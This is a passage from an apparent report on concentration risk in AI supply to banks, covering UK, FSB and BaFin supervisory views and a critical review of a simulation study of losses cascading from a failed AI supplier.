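The United Kingdom has a similar regime for "critical third parties", which, according to Raconteur, gives regulators direct oversight of suppliers whose disruption could affect several financial institutions. The Treasury chooses the companies, whereas in the EU the supervisory authorities do. Both regimes start from the needs of financial firms, so the UK one can also miss companies far up the AI supply chain. In minutes quoted by Raconteur, a Bank of England group that discusses AI with the industry attributes concentration to "underlying characteristics of AI provision", particularly in models and computing, where alternatives can be scarce. If that is right, supervision will not reduce concentration, though it can make the dominant suppliers more reliable.

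The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, warned in October 2025 that financial firms could come to rely on too few suppliers of generative AI, and it proposed indicators for national authorities to track. According to PYMNTS, it also offered to help countries align their indicators and categories, which implies that the categories do not match yet. If one country counts banks' chatbots as AI services from the model's developer and another counts them as software from a reseller, their combined figures would understate how many banks use that developer.

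Nikolas Speer of BaFin linked the two problems two months later. Speaking at a conference on IT resilience, he described an "increasing clustering" of model developers, cloud providers, chip makers and data centres through shareholdings, purchases of computing power and other contracts. He told banks that this would pose at least the same challenges as their use of cloud services already does. A bank might buy AI from one company and cloud computing from another to spread its risk, then find that the second owns part of the first and runs its models. DORA registers would record both contracts but not the shareholding. Speer complained that such ties are hard to see from outside, and they would remain so even for a supervisor with every bank's register.

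### Simulating the failure of an AI supplier

*Cyber-Financial Contagion* (Leytes, 2026) simulates how losses from a compromised AI supplier move through a banking system, which is one way a map of suppliers might be used. Leytes works at NICE Actimize, which sells banks software for fighting financial crime.

The network has four layers: 60 AI suppliers, 220 banks, the loans between banks, and the banks' customers. It has 2,476 links from suppliers to banks and 1,400 between banks. When a supplier gets into trouble, the banks that rely on it work less well. The trouble can also spread between suppliers. A badly impaired bank passes losses to other banks in proportion to the exposures between them, and a bank fails when the losses it receives exceed a set share of its capital.

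| Where the trouble starts | Banks impaired at the peak | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| One of the most important suppliers | 128 | $1,612 billion |
| One of middling importance | 71 | $194 billion |
| One of low importance | 12 | about zero |
| Two of the most important at once | 187 | $3,021 billion |
| One of the most important, with repairs taking twice as long | 152 | $2,342 billion |

Leytes invented all the data, including the number of banks each supplier serves, the loans between banks and the suppliers' past incidents, using patterns that resemble published descriptions of real markets. None of these figures is a forecast. In this invented data, the largest supplier serves 194 of the 220 banks.

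The losses are probably too high because, in each step, a supplier in trouble is assumed to have a 10% chance of affecting any other supplier that shares a bank with it. The average supplier shares a bank with about 41 of the other 59 and takes 1/0.18 = 5.6 steps to recover. At the start, one supplier in trouble would therefore affect about 0.10 × 41 × 5.6 = 23 others, so trouble at almost any well-connected supplier spreads to most of the industry. Leytes acknowledges that this is a simplification and that real suppliers affect each other through shared software and login systems. Neither Amazon's nor Cloudflare's account describes trouble passing to a rival merely because the two shared a customer.

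Leytes also trained a model to predict which suppliers would cause a cascade of losses. Its AUC, a ranking score, was 0.82, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The study compares the model with simpler methods and with versions that leave out some of the data.

| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Full model | 0.817 |
| Random forest, a standard method | 0.805 |
| Full model without data on links | 0.797 |
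| Simulating each supplier's failure and counting impaired banks | 0.786 |
| Full model without past incidents | 0.774 |
| Links to the largest banks only | 0.744 |
| Fixed traits only, such as market share and repair time | 0.703 |

Links alone did better than market shares and other fixed traits, the comparison that matters most for supervision by sector. But adding links to a model that already had past incidents and fixed traits raised its score by only 0.020. If perhaps a quarter of the 60 suppliers cause a cascade, the sampling error in each score would be about 0.07, so differences this small may be due to chance.

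The test is also easier than a real one because the correct answers come from the same simulator that produced the data, which Leytes says biases the results upwards. The formula that decides whether a past incident spread uses the incident's severity, the supplier's importance and the repair time. The model has access to all three, and the formula does not use links. If this formula also determined the correct answers in the test, the small contribution of links would result from how Leytes built the data and reveal little about real suppliers. On a second invented network with the same statistical patterns, the score fell to 0.791.

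Leytes proposes replacing the invented links with data from DORA registers. The registers would supply the links from suppliers to banks, and supervisors could add the loans between banks from their own records. The chance that one AI supplier's trouble affects another would still be a guess, because the registers record what banks buy. Data on the links between suppliers would have to come from the suppliers.
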